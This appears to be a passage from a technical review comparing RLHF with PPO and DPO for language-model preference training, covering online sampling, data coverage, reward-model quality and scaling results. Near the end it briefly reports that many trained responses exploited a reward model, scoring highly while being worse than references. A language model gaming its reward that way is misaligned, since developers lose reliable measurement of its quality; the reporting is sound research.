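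An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human judges, labelled pairs from four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. The researchers trained the offline policies directly on these labels. For the online policies, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same labels, then used it to label fresh responses. The online runs therefore received no extra information about the large model's preferences, and their labels contained the smaller model's errors.

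Online training still did better. At a given KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. This was despite the offline method's tuning advantage. Tang and colleagues pooled its results over several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, but used only one setting for the online method. Both methods eventually got worse as they over-optimized.

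**Coverage.** Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and used them as an offline dataset. This dataset had the same coverage as the online run, but it barely improved offline training, except on Chatbot Arena. When they kept the original order, offline training reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected, since both then perform the same updates.

The order may matter because fresh responses correct the policy's current mistakes. If the policy starts to favour a bad kind of response at step 2,000, an online run immediately produces examples of it and trains against them. In the shuffled data, many of those examples arrive before the problem develops or long after.

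**Response quality.** They then built a dataset of responses from a fully trained online policy with a very high win rate, and used the large preference model to label the pairs. Offline training on this dataset improved the SFT model only slightly. Standard theory predicts that offline training will improve on the policy that generated the data, but that prediction again assumes full coverage, and a highly trained policy produces a narrow range of responses.

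This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that good chosen responses matter most. But Tang and colleagues took both responses in each pair from the same strong policy, so the pairs probably had little contrast and were far from what the SFT model would write. Geng and colleagues also found that DPO can do harm when both responses are better than the policy's own.

The separate preference model ranked fresh pairs more accurately than the offline policies did when used as classifiers. This agrees with the evidence on implicit rewards, although the preference model also had the advantage of reading both responses together. But a policy's ranking accuracy didn't predict the quality of its responses. On the original datasets, offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs correctly and online policies slightly under 50%, yet the online policies wrote better responses.

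That result rules out a simple version of the explanation, in which improving a policy's ability to tell better responses from worse ones also improves the responses it generates. The separate preference model's accuracy may still have helped, because the online runs used its labels throughout.

To check whether DPO-style losses caused the gap, Tang and colleagues tried plain SFT on the better response in each pair, which does not penalize the worse one. Online training still did better except on Chatbot Arena. But with this loss, training on the shuffled data worked about as well as training online, so coverage explains the gap much better than it does with DPO-style losses.

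When they increased the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and ordinary offline training shrank slowly. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled data shrank considerably on two of the three tasks they tested.

Tang and colleagues overstate the case against coverage when they present their results as evidence against all five explanations. The coverage explanation failed for small models with one type of loss, but did better with the SFT loss, on Chatbot Arena and as the models grew. Policies in current use are usually larger than any in this experiment, so coverage may explain more of the gap for them.

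Tang and colleagues also built offline pairs from the SFT model, an online policy after 800 steps and the same policy after 4,000. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked much better than pairs from the two later policies, even though the later responses were better and differed clearly in quality. If a developer can collect data only once, the best choice seems to be responses close to what the starting model writes, which resemble those from the first stage of an online run.

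### When do fresh responses matter?

Fresh responses should matter most when the policy must change a lot. Tajwar and colleagues tested this with rewards they could control. In one task, shorter responses were always better, so the starting model would almost never write the ideal response. In another, the best response had the average length of the existing data, so the starting model was already near the goal. A third task also rewarded short responses, but its preference data had a very different range of lengths from the starting model's responses.

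They trained policies with PPO and varied how old the samples were when the policy learned from them. In the two tasks that rewarded short responses, policies trained on fresher samples improved faster and ended up better, and the effect was larger when the preference data were unlike the starting model's responses. In the average-length task, freshness made almost no difference. Two simpler methods showed much the same pattern, apart from some unstable runs.

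The next comparison covers three cells of the two-by-two table. In both short-response tasks, online DPO learned faster and reached a better policy than offline DPO or PPO. In the average-length task, all the methods performed about equally well. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that fresh sampling supplies the right responses and that DPO's direct comparison extracts a stronger, less noisy signal from them. They don't claim that online DPO will always beat PPO.

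Unlike plain SFT, DPO and PPO both actively make some responses less likely, which Tajwar and colleagues call a negative gradient. Even without fresh responses, DPO beat SFT trained on the chosen responses in the short-response tasks, on AlpacaFarm and on UltraFeedback. Because DPO and PPO share this benefit, comparing them doesn't measure it and may make the algorithm look less important than it is.

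People and model judges often prefer longer answers than the SFT model writes, so the model may have to move some distance from its starting point to do well on chat benchmarks. That would fit the large effect of fresh responses on AlpacaEval 2 in Lanchantin and colleagues' runs, although some of the increase may come from the reward model's preference for length. They report that responses tended to get longer during online training on chat prompts, and they used a length-adjusted reward to choose which checkpoint to keep.

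### How fresh do the responses need to be?

Generating responses takes most of the time in PPO, so developers want to generate them in large batches. But the policy has then already changed by the time it learns from the later responses in a batch. Ivison and colleagues tested the effect of this delay by increasing the number of prompts per sampling batch while still updating the policy after every 64 responses. With a batch of 512, the last responses are seven updates old when the policy learns from them.

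| Prompts per sampling batch | Responses per prompt | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

(The runs with more responses per prompt also used more responses for each update.)

Batches eight times larger made training five times faster but lowered the average score by 0.6 points. Ivison and colleagues conclude that fully fresh responses are needed "to get the extra mile offered by PPO".

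The difference of 0.6 comes from single runs and is within the noise estimated earlier. It is also hard to believe that using responses at most seven updates old, in a run of roughly 900 updates, would remove almost all of PPO's lead over DPO, which scores 61.0 on the same data. Still, all three faster runs scored below the baseline, which is weak evidence for a small real loss.

PPO may also have particular difficulty with old samples. In an earlier version of the experiment, the probabilities and value estimates that PPO uses were slightly out of date as well, and training became very unstable. The value model hadn't learned fast enough to give reliable estimates. Recomputing the probabilities and value estimates before every update fixed the problem.

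DPO tolerates much older responses. On maths, Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the model that writes the responses only once every 100 updates and scored 58.9 on MATH500, against 58.7 for fully online DPO. On chat, refreshing every 5 or 10 updates came close to fully online results, but refreshing every 100 was too unstable with their settings. They had only 1,000 chat prompts, so 100 updates meant about three passes through them. Tang and colleagues likewise found that shuffling their online data did harm only when the shuffling was heavy.

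Semi-online training lets many machines generate responses in parallel while the policy trains. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two methods that deliberately move further from pure on-policy sampling. They mix fresh responses with uniformly sampled ones and converge faster.

Reusing a sample affects PPO differently from using it late. In Tajwar and colleagues' short-response task, PPO did about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one, but larger batches, which delayed each sample's single use, slowed it down. Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's tolerance of reuse to its correction for old samples, which removes those that no longer fit the policy. A reused sample has usually contributed to an update before PPO drops it, whereas PPO may drop a sample in a large batch before its only update.

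### Do extra prompts help?

Extra unlabelled prompts can't explain any of the 0.7-point gap, because PPO and DPO used the same prompts in that comparison. Such prompts could give PPO a further advantage, but online DPO could use them too, since it needs only a prompt and a scorer.

Ivison and colleagues first tried prompts aimed at one skill, maths. They ran PPO with each of their four reward models on three sets of prompts: questions from GSM8K's training set, maths questions from several datasets, and 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts. They then measured the resulting models' GSM8K scores.

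With either 70B reward model, training on the GSM8K questions helped a lot. The best policy scored 62%, up from 46% for the SFT model. PPO with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model and all the UltraFeedback prompts reached 58%, so much of the 16-point gain didn't require matching prompts. Still, the GSM8K set was far smaller than the UltraFeedback set, and it gave the best maths score of any PPO run in the study.

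Weaker reward models didn't benefit in the same way. With the 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, both sets of maths prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own prompts. Ivison and colleagues suspect that this reward model performed poorly on unfamiliar prompts. Two other reward models, the 13B model trained on mixed data and the 70B model trained on UltraFeedback, gained little from the broader set of maths prompts.

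The researchers then tested whether extra prompts helped more generally. They used Tülu 2 70B to find 20,000 maths and 20,000 coding prompts and combined them with UltraFeedback's. They then randomly sampled a set of the original size from this mix, so about 60% of the prompts still came from UltraFeedback.

| Reward model | GSM8K, UltraFeedback → mixed prompts | Coding | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
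| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 → 54.5 | 47.7 → 47.8 | 62.2 → 61.9 |
| 13B, mixed data | 51.0 → 50.5 | 46.8 → 43.8 | 61.6 → 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 → 56.5 | 47.3 → 48.4 | 62.8 → 62.4 |
| 70B, mixed data | 51.5 → 52.0 | 46.1 → 44.9 | 61.8 → 61.1 |

The average fell by about half a point with all four reward models. Each drop is small enough to be noise, but a drop in all four cases makes a general benefit unlikely. Even maths and coding, which the new prompts targeted, didn't improve consistently. Keeping all the UltraFeedback prompts and adding the new ones didn't help either, so the loss of UltraFeedback prompts doesn't fully explain the result.

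With Llama 3 8B as the policy, the mixed prompts lowered the average score from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. Ivison and colleagues don't explain this result. The cause could be a reward model that is inaccurate on the new prompts, or a single failed run.

UltraFeedback already covers a wide range of tasks, so general prompts may have had little to add. They might help more with a narrower dataset. The evidence supports using extra prompts when a developer wants one particular skill and has a reward model that can judge it.

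### Fresh responses still need a scorer

The policy can't learn about quality from unlabelled responses, so every method that uses fresh responses also needs a source of labels, which makes it hard to credit the gain to sampling alone. In Lin and colleagues' iterative DPO runs, for example, fresh responses helped much more when an explicit reward model scored them than when the implicit reward did.

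The preference model also became less accurate during Tang and colleagues' online runs, as the policy moved away from the data they had trained the preference model on. Fresh sampling therefore takes the policy toward responses that the preference model is less able to judge, whereas the labels in a fixed dataset stay the same.

Online training with a weak scorer can do harm that is not reflected in its scores. Oh and colleagues ran online DPO for harmlessness with several judges, including a small reward model based on DeBERTa, an older language model. According to that judge, some trained policies beat the SFT model more than 90% of the time, but their accuracy on standard benchmarks had fallen by more than 10 points. Stronger judges gave lower win rates and usually caused less damage.

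Training improves only what the scorer measures, even when the scorer is good. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on chat prompts alone, with Athene-RM-8B scoring the responses, online DPO nearly doubled the AlpacaEval 2 win rate but lowered the MATH500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. When they trained on chat and maths together, with the answer checker scoring the maths, the model scored 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 57.3 on MATH500. Both runs used online DPO with fresh responses, so the difference came from the prompts and the scorer.

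## Under what conditions should RLHF and DPO reach different policies?

In theory, RLHF and DPO can reach the same policy, because DPO's loss is derived by solving the RLHF objective analytically. When they reach different policies, some assumption behind that equivalence has failed. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) identifies which failures favour which method.

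### When both methods reach the same policy

RLHF and DPO should reach the same policy under ideal conditions. Suppose unlimited preference pairs cover every response the reference model might write, and labellers choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Suppose also that training always finds the best solution, the reward model can represent the true reward, and the policy can represent the optimal policy. RLHF's reward model then learns the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, and reinforcement learning finds the optimal policy for it. DPO fits its implicit reward to the same choices, so this reward must also match the true one, and only the optimal policy has that implicit reward.

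Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a version that doesn't need unlimited data. They assume instead that the explicit reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as DPO's implicit reward. Both methods then search the same set of rewards for the one that makes the labels most probable, so they pick the same one. Reinforcement learning changes nothing after that, because the best policy for an implicit reward is the policy that defines it. (With a KL penalty toward a reference model, the proof also needs a policy flexible enough to fit the labels as well as any policy could.)

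This result holds even if the dataset leaves out many responses, but it guarantees only that both methods have the same set of best solutions. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, that set included both a sensible policy and a useless one, because they fit a dataset containing only A and B equally well. Training can therefore still lead RLHF and DPO to different policies.

### When a model can't represent its target

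A network can represent only some reward functions or policies, whatever values its parameters take. Shi and colleagues compare four cases, still assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization. They judge each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimal policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
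| **Policy can't** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

DPO has the advantage when the reward model is too limited to represent the labellers' preferences but the policy is not. RLHF then learns a distorted reward and optimizes the policy for it, whereas DPO can fit the optimal policy directly to the labellers' choices. This might happen when the reward model is much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

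RLHF has the advantage when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network is too limited to represent the optimal policy. RLHF learns the true reward and then optimizes for the best policy the network can represent. DPO fits the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labellers' choices, which may be a different policy.

If the reward model and the policy are both too limited, the result depends on how their limits compare. When they can represent the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, for the reason Swamy and colleagues give. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can beat both methods in this case, but in their analysis online DPO receives true preference labels for its new responses, while the reward model is trained only on the original pairs.

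Even when one model can represent everything the other can and more, either method can still produce the better policy. The more flexible model fits the labels better on average over the dataset, but the final policy depends most on the rewards of the responses it comes to favour, and the more flexible model may fit those less well.

### An example in which DPO makes the policy worse

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show how badly DPO can do when the policy is too limited. They prove that, with unlimited data, DPO picks the implicit reward $\hat r$ that minimizes

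$$\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n(x,y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{\hat r}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs that compare responses $y$ and $y'$, $P^*$ is the true probability that a labeller prefers $y$, and $P_{\hat r}$ is that probability under the implicit reward. The counts matter only when no implicit reward fits every comparison perfectly. In that case, DPO gives up accuracy on rare comparisons to fit the common ones.

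In the example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the first response's probability therefore lowers the second's. The policy starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely.

Now suppose that nearly all the pairs compare the first response with the third. Labellers usually prefer the first, so DPO raises $\theta$, which makes the second response, the best of the three, less likely. With $\beta = 1$, the formulas give these results:

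| | First response (reward 1) | Second response (reward 2) | Third response (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare first and third | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

With unlimited data, a reward model can learn all three rewards even though some comparisons are rare, so the imbalance doesn't harm RLHF. If the reward model is accurate, RLHF also can't lower the average reward, because it can always leave the policy unchanged, which incurs no KL penalty.

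The starting policy gives every response a one-in-three chance, so gaps in the data can't explain DPO's failure here. Online DPO, which trains on fresh responses, doesn't always do better. Shi and colleagues prove that when the policy is too limited, it can end at the same inferior policy as offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its updates resemble those of RLHF.

Still, a policy with one parameter is far more restricted than a language model with billions, and the example doesn't show how restricted a real policy is. The general analysis by Gopalan and colleagues also assumes a $\beta$ large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model, but developers usually set $\beta$ to 0.1 or less.

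Their proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds a trainable correction to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty steers these corrections toward changes in reward that would not alter the policy RLHF chooses. The corrections can then account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, which would otherwise pull the policy in the wrong direction.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. They did not run RLHF, so we can't tell how much of RLHF's advantage AuxDPO recovers. A 14-point gain on exam questions from chat preferences is surprisingly large, given that factuality barely moved in Ivison and colleagues' runs. Some of the gain may come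 from the model learning to give answers in the expected form.

### Why DPO may need more data

The comparison so far assumes unlimited preference data. With finite data, Shi and colleagues also argue that DPO needs more preference pairs than a reward model does, even if both networks can represent their targets.

A reward model only has to score complete responses. A policy writes one token at a time, so it must know how promising each partial response is. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by a factor of $e^{q^*/\beta}$ and then normalizes. At the last token, $q^*$ equals the true reward. Before that, it depends on what the reference model would write next:

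$$q^*(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,q^*(s)/\beta}\big]$$

where $s$ is the token that follows $y_t$.

For example, suppose responses have two tokens and $\beta = 1$. The reward is 1 if the second token is "thanks" and 0 otherwise, so the first token has no reward of its own. After the first token A, the reference model writes "thanks" 90% of the time, and after B, 10% of the time. Then

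$$q^*(A) = \log(0.9e + 0.1) \approx 0.93, \qquad q^*(B) = \log(0.1e + 0.9) \approx 0.16$$

The optimal policy therefore multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 2.2. A reward model can ignore the first token, but DPO has to learn a value for it that depends on the reference model's output probabilities. With thousands of possible first tokens, DPO has to learn thousands of these values.

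Shi and colleagues turn this into a theorem about a simplified task with two-token responses. Each token has $d$ features, and only $k$ of them affect the reward for the first token. The reward model's target is sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero. Adding the reference model's habits makes DPO's target dense, so nearly every feature can matter. With $n$ preference pairs, the squared error in the learned reward differences grows in proportion to

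$$\frac{k \log d}{n} \ \text{ for the reward model} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{d}{n} \ \text{ for DPO}$$

With $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$, these come to about 0.007 and 0.1, ignoring constants, so the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller. The advantage shrinks if the reward is less sparse. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features were enough. At 5%, $k$ would be 50 and the factor would fall to about 3.

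The theorem has limited relevance to ordinary training because the 0.007 error requires an estimator that directly limits the number of nonzero weights, which is generally impractical with many features. For a practical alternative that penalizes the total size of the weights, Shi and colleagues prove only an error bound of about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, or 0.08 here, which is hardly better than DPO's 0.1.

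Their proof that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ also applies only when $n$ is at least around $d^2$, which is a million pairs in this example. At that size, DPO's rate is 0.001 and the guarantee for the practical estimator is 0.008, so the proven advantage depends on the impractical estimator. In their study of implicit rewards, Razin and colleagues also object that the result needs an unusual kind of reward model and an estimation method tailored to one particular true reward.

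The argument about $q^*$ extends beyond the theorem to any language model that generates one token at a time. It suggests that a policy will often need more capacity than a reward model to represent its target. If so, RLHF should have the advantage more often than DPO when the policy and reward model are the same size.

### Testing the predictions on GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. The true reward came from a public model that scores harmlessness, and they repeated each experiment with three random seeds. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They used the online version of DPO.

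RLHF did better than DPO with the true reward and a weakened policy. DPO did better with a weakened reward model, whether the policy was full or weakened. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's advantage when both were weakened to how weak the reward model was.

With both at full strength, RLHF's advantage grew as the researchers raised the scale of the reward from 0.4 to 4. Both methods have the same ideal solution in this case, so the difference comes from how they optimize toward it. Online DPO's loss approximates the RLHF objective, and the approximation gets worse as the differences between rewards grow.

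They also trained explicit and implicit rewards on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. The explicit reward did better when data were scarce, for both harmlessness and overall quality labels. This agrees with the sample-size theory, but they did not measure how sparse the true reward was. An implicit reward that relies on exact wording, as Razin and colleagues describe, would also do worse with fewer examples.

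Freezing layers limits a model much more than a developer would normally accept, so the experiments show which way a severe limit pushes the result, but not how often ordinary models have such limits. Shi and colleagues also apply their four cases to published comparisons, suggesting, for instance, that DPO beat PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments because the reward model was weak. That may be right, but the theory allows either method to win when the policy and reward models are both limited. Without a separate measure of each model's limits, almost any published result can fit one of the cases.

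### Why does reinforcement learning help if sampling adds no information?

In most RLHF, people label the preference pairs once. The reward model's information about their preferences comes only from those labels and the pretrained network it starts from, and DPO has access to both. The reward model's scores for the policy's new responses contain no new human judgments. Swamy and colleagues point out that passing the data through a reward model can only lose information about what people prefer, yet online methods usually work better.

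To look for the reason, they trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both the offline and online runs. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy and learned from the same pairs. In the online runs, it picked the best and worst of 25 fresh summaries for each prompt. Training used only its rankings, so the spread of its scores can't explain the results.

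The conference version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the share of comparisons that each model won against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

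Online DPO from the SFT model beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both sizes, with the same number of training steps. Swamy and colleagues then tested other explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rates by only about half a point, which is evidence against the explanation that extra samples simply make the optimization easier.

Their own explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, which computer scientists call a generation-verification gap. In a maze, for example, a model that judges routes only needs to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To produce routes, it has to learn the right direction at every junction, which takes many more examples.

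Neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple functions than complicated ones. On this view, RLHF first finds a simple reward that fits the labels and then computes a good policy for it, so it searches only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches all the policies its network can represent, including many that fit the same labels but are not optimal for any simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, RLHF gives the same result as fitting the policy directly to the labels with the search limited to RLHF's smaller set.

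The reward model adds no information about what people prefer, but it favours simple explanations of their choices. If people's preferences are simple, this bias can substitute for additional data. With unlimited data, the advantage should disappear, because the labels alone would determine the policy.

### Removing the difference between judging and writing

The hypothesis predicts that online training should stop helping if writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

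They first had the models write two-word summaries, which require little planning. DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this only to 23.2%. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary matches the wording of a human-written reference. A reward model could predict that score precisely only if it had learned the reference summaries, and a policy that had learned them could copy them. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and the score was 0.352 after the additional online round.

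These results fit the prediction, but changing the task also had other effects. Two-word summaries leave less room for one method to improve on another. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model was not given the reference summaries for new posts, so its scores may have been poor. Online training with a poor reward model wouldn't be expected to help, whether or not writing a summary is harder than judging one.

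Another experiment by Swamy and colleagues gives some support to a different explanation, that the gap between offline and online DPO depends on where the offline responses come from. The original pairs contained summaries by a variety of models. When the researchers replaced them with pairs written by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o, offline DPO won 56.8% of comparisons and online DPO starting from the SFT model won 58.8%. The gap fell from 6.4 points to 2.0, even though judging summaries was presumably still easier than writing them.

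Swamy and colleagues emphasize that a round of online DPO starting from the offline DPO model still reached 65.2%. That is a large gain, but this model had also received an extra round of training. The smaller gap suggests that part of the original advantage came from using the policy's own responses, though the change of labeller may have contributed.

The 2025 preprint also reports that the gap between online and offline DPO stayed at around 10 to 12 points across different amounts of preference data. Swamy and colleagues argue that even the full dataset is far too small for the gap to start closing. They may be right, but a constant gap is not evidence for their prediction that it eventually disappears.

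On reasoning tasks, *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL Is Suboptimal* (Setlur et al.) finds that the advantage of methods using verification grows as models write longer solutions, provided the base model's correct solutions vary enough. The paper doesn't compare DPO with RLHF, but it supports the idea that learning to check answers can be more efficient than learning only to imitate them.

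### Can an implicit reward judge well without writing well?

Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can learn to judge responses without learning to generate good ones, and their experiment with routes through networks confirmed it. Their result is about how accurately an implicit reward ranks responses. Swamy and colleagues use the generation-verification hypothesis to explain why one policy writes better responses than another, so the result doesn't directly contradict that hypothesis.

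In fact, Razin and colleagues' proof does not describe a failure that is specific to DPO. Suppose correct answers have a reward of $\delta$ and incorrect ones a reward of 0. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective then writes correct answers with probability

$$\pi^*(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})}{1 + (e^{\delta/\beta}-1)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})}$$

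This is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's probability, the same limit as in Razin and colleagues' theorem. If the reference model almost never produces a correct answer and the reward is small compared with $\beta$, even a perfect run of RLHF will yield a policy that rarely produces one. The optimal policy's implicit reward would still rank every answer correctly.

Razin and colleagues undermine one part of Swamy and colleagues' case. Swamy and colleagues found that implicit rewards were less accurate than explicit ones on held-out pairs, and argued that this was because an implicit reward has to learn something as complicated as a policy. The experiment with routes is evidence against this explanation, so reliance on exact wording is a better-supported explanation for the difference in accuracy.

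The formula for $q^*$ suggests why the routes were a favourable case for implicit rewards. $q^*$ stays close to zero as long as the reference model is very unlikely to complete a correct route from the current point. The policy then has little to learn about the early tokens, and most of the reward can come from the last few, when checking the route is easy. Summaries are different, because many openings can lead to a good one and the policy has to learn which are more promising. So the experiment shows that implicit rewards can learn to judge efficiently, but not that they do so on ordinary text.

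The two explanations also lead to different predictions for very short responses. Swamy and colleagues expect the difference between the methods to vanish when a response is a single token, since there is nothing to plan. Razin and colleagues' theorem about unfamiliar tokens covers single-token responses, and it shows that the explicit reward can still do better. The test with two-word summaries fits the first prediction but doesn't rule out the second, because the summaries may have used mostly familiar words. A test with one-word answers that never appeared in training would distinguish the two explanations.

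### The gap depends on the quality of the two rewards

Shi and colleagues draw one conclusion that applies to all four of their cases. With perfect optimization, the RLHF policy is the best available policy for the explicit reward, and the DPO policy is the best available policy for its own implicit reward:

$$\pi_{\text{RLHF}} = \arg\max_{\pi} V_{r_{\text{explicit}}}(\pi), \qquad \pi_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\max_{\pi} V_{r_{\text{implicit}}}(\pi)$$

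where $V_r(\pi)$ is the average reward under $r$ minus the KL penalty. The two policies can then differ only because the rewards differ. Some of the DPO–PPO gap that a comparison credits to the algorithm may therefore belong to the reward. The advantage of online DPO in Swamy and colleagues' runs can't come from PPO's clipping or value model, because neither was involved. Lin and colleagues' iterative DPO experiment, in which only the reward differed, also fits this account.

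"Quality" here means more than accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' equations, one reward is better than another if the policy that maximizes it earns more true reward, which nearly restates that the policy is better. To predict results from reward quality, a developer must measure it in some other way. The usual measure is accuracy on held-out pairs, but it predicted little among the decent reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

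Real training also falls short of perfect optimization, for example because reward variance is low or PPO settings are poorly chosen. The equations leave out these effects, which come from the optimizer or its interaction with the reward. The four cases predict which method should do better under given limits, but not by how many benchmark points.

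## Does the ranking hold for other models, scales and tasks?

Ivison and colleagues repeated their recipe on one other model, Llama 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same example answers as Tülu 2. Its average score was 61.3 after SFT, 64.1 with DPO, 64.9 with PPO, and 65.8 with PPO and a 70B reward model. Adding the mixed prompts to that last setup lowered the score to 58.9.

| Change to the recipe | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
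|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | +4.2 | +2.8 |
| PPO instead of DPO | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| 70B reward model instead of one the policy's size | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Mixed prompts added for PPO | −0.4 | −6.9 |

On Llama 3, the larger reward model adds slightly more than the switch to PPO. Both gains are small enough to be noise, so these runs don't show which matters more. They also don't test whether preference data matters most, because UltraFeedback was the only dataset.

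PPO's lead over DPO also has a different source with Llama 3, as all of it comes from instruction following, where PPO scored 56.0 and DPO 50.4. PPO averaged 0.2 points below DPO across the other five categories. (The paper's text says that DPO did better on Llama 3, but its scores show the reverse.) In coding, where PPO had led on all five datasets with Llama 2, the two methods were 0.3 points apart and both scored below the SFT model. The researchers reused their Llama 2 settings, which may have suited one method better than the other.

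The fall with mixed prompts spanned several skills. Reasoning accounts for about half of it, but truthfulness also dropped by 10.4 points and coding by 6.8, even though the new prompts targeted coding.

### Larger models and more prompts

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, varied several parts of RLHF at once, using GLM4 models. Their reward models had 9 or 32 billion parameters in the main experiments, and the policy generated 1 to 16 responses per prompt. They also compared PPO with GRPO. The table gives a 9B policy's average score on five benchmarks of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Its average after SFT was 50.7.

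| Reward model | Responses per prompt | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 9B | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

Averaged over the other settings, the larger reward model adds about 1 point, sampling 16 responses instead of 4 adds about half a point, and replacing PPO with GRPO adds almost nothing. The reward model ranks above the algorithm in this study. But the study has no DPO runs, and PPO differs much less from GRPO than from DPO, because PPO and GRPO both learn from fresh responses scored by the same reward model.

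The larger reward model also helped less when there were more responses per prompt, adding 1.4 points on average with 4 responses but only 0.7 with 16. On AlignBench, a test of general chat, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one had fitted noise in the preference labels. Like Ivison and colleagues, they found that best-of-N scores improved far more than the trained policy did.

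Most gains levelled off early. Sampling more responses per prompt helped most when going from one to four. Over a run with more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but maths and coding scores rose quickly and then hardly changed. Only the gains from adding reward model training data showed no clear limit. Adding new maths questions raised best-of-N accuracy almost linearly, up to all 11,000 available, and helped more than adding solutions to the same questions. The researchers didn't check whether the added questions also improved a policy trained with the reward model.

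RLHF also helped larger policies less. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on three reasoning and coding benchmarks fell from 4.4 points for a 9B policy to 1.9 for a 200B one. The gains also shrank with a 200B reward model, so the drop isn't only due to the 32B model being too small to judge a 200B policy. Larger policies may have less to gain because they start from higher scores.

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the policy training prompts, the part that Ivison and colleagues ranked last. They trained ByteDance models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters with PPO. Adding 5 million prompts to their original 1 million left the smaller model's score unchanged at 37.7.

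This may be because many responses exploited the reward model. The model compared each response with a reference answer and scored it from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant equally good. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the researchers read them, they found that many high-scoring responses were worse than the reference.

So they kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts and moved coding and maths to the start of training. This raised the average by 1.1 points at both model sizes. On a harder test, the gain was 1.4 points for the 150B model and 1.2 for the other. Choosing the prompts produced 1.1 of the 150B model's 1.4 points. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%.

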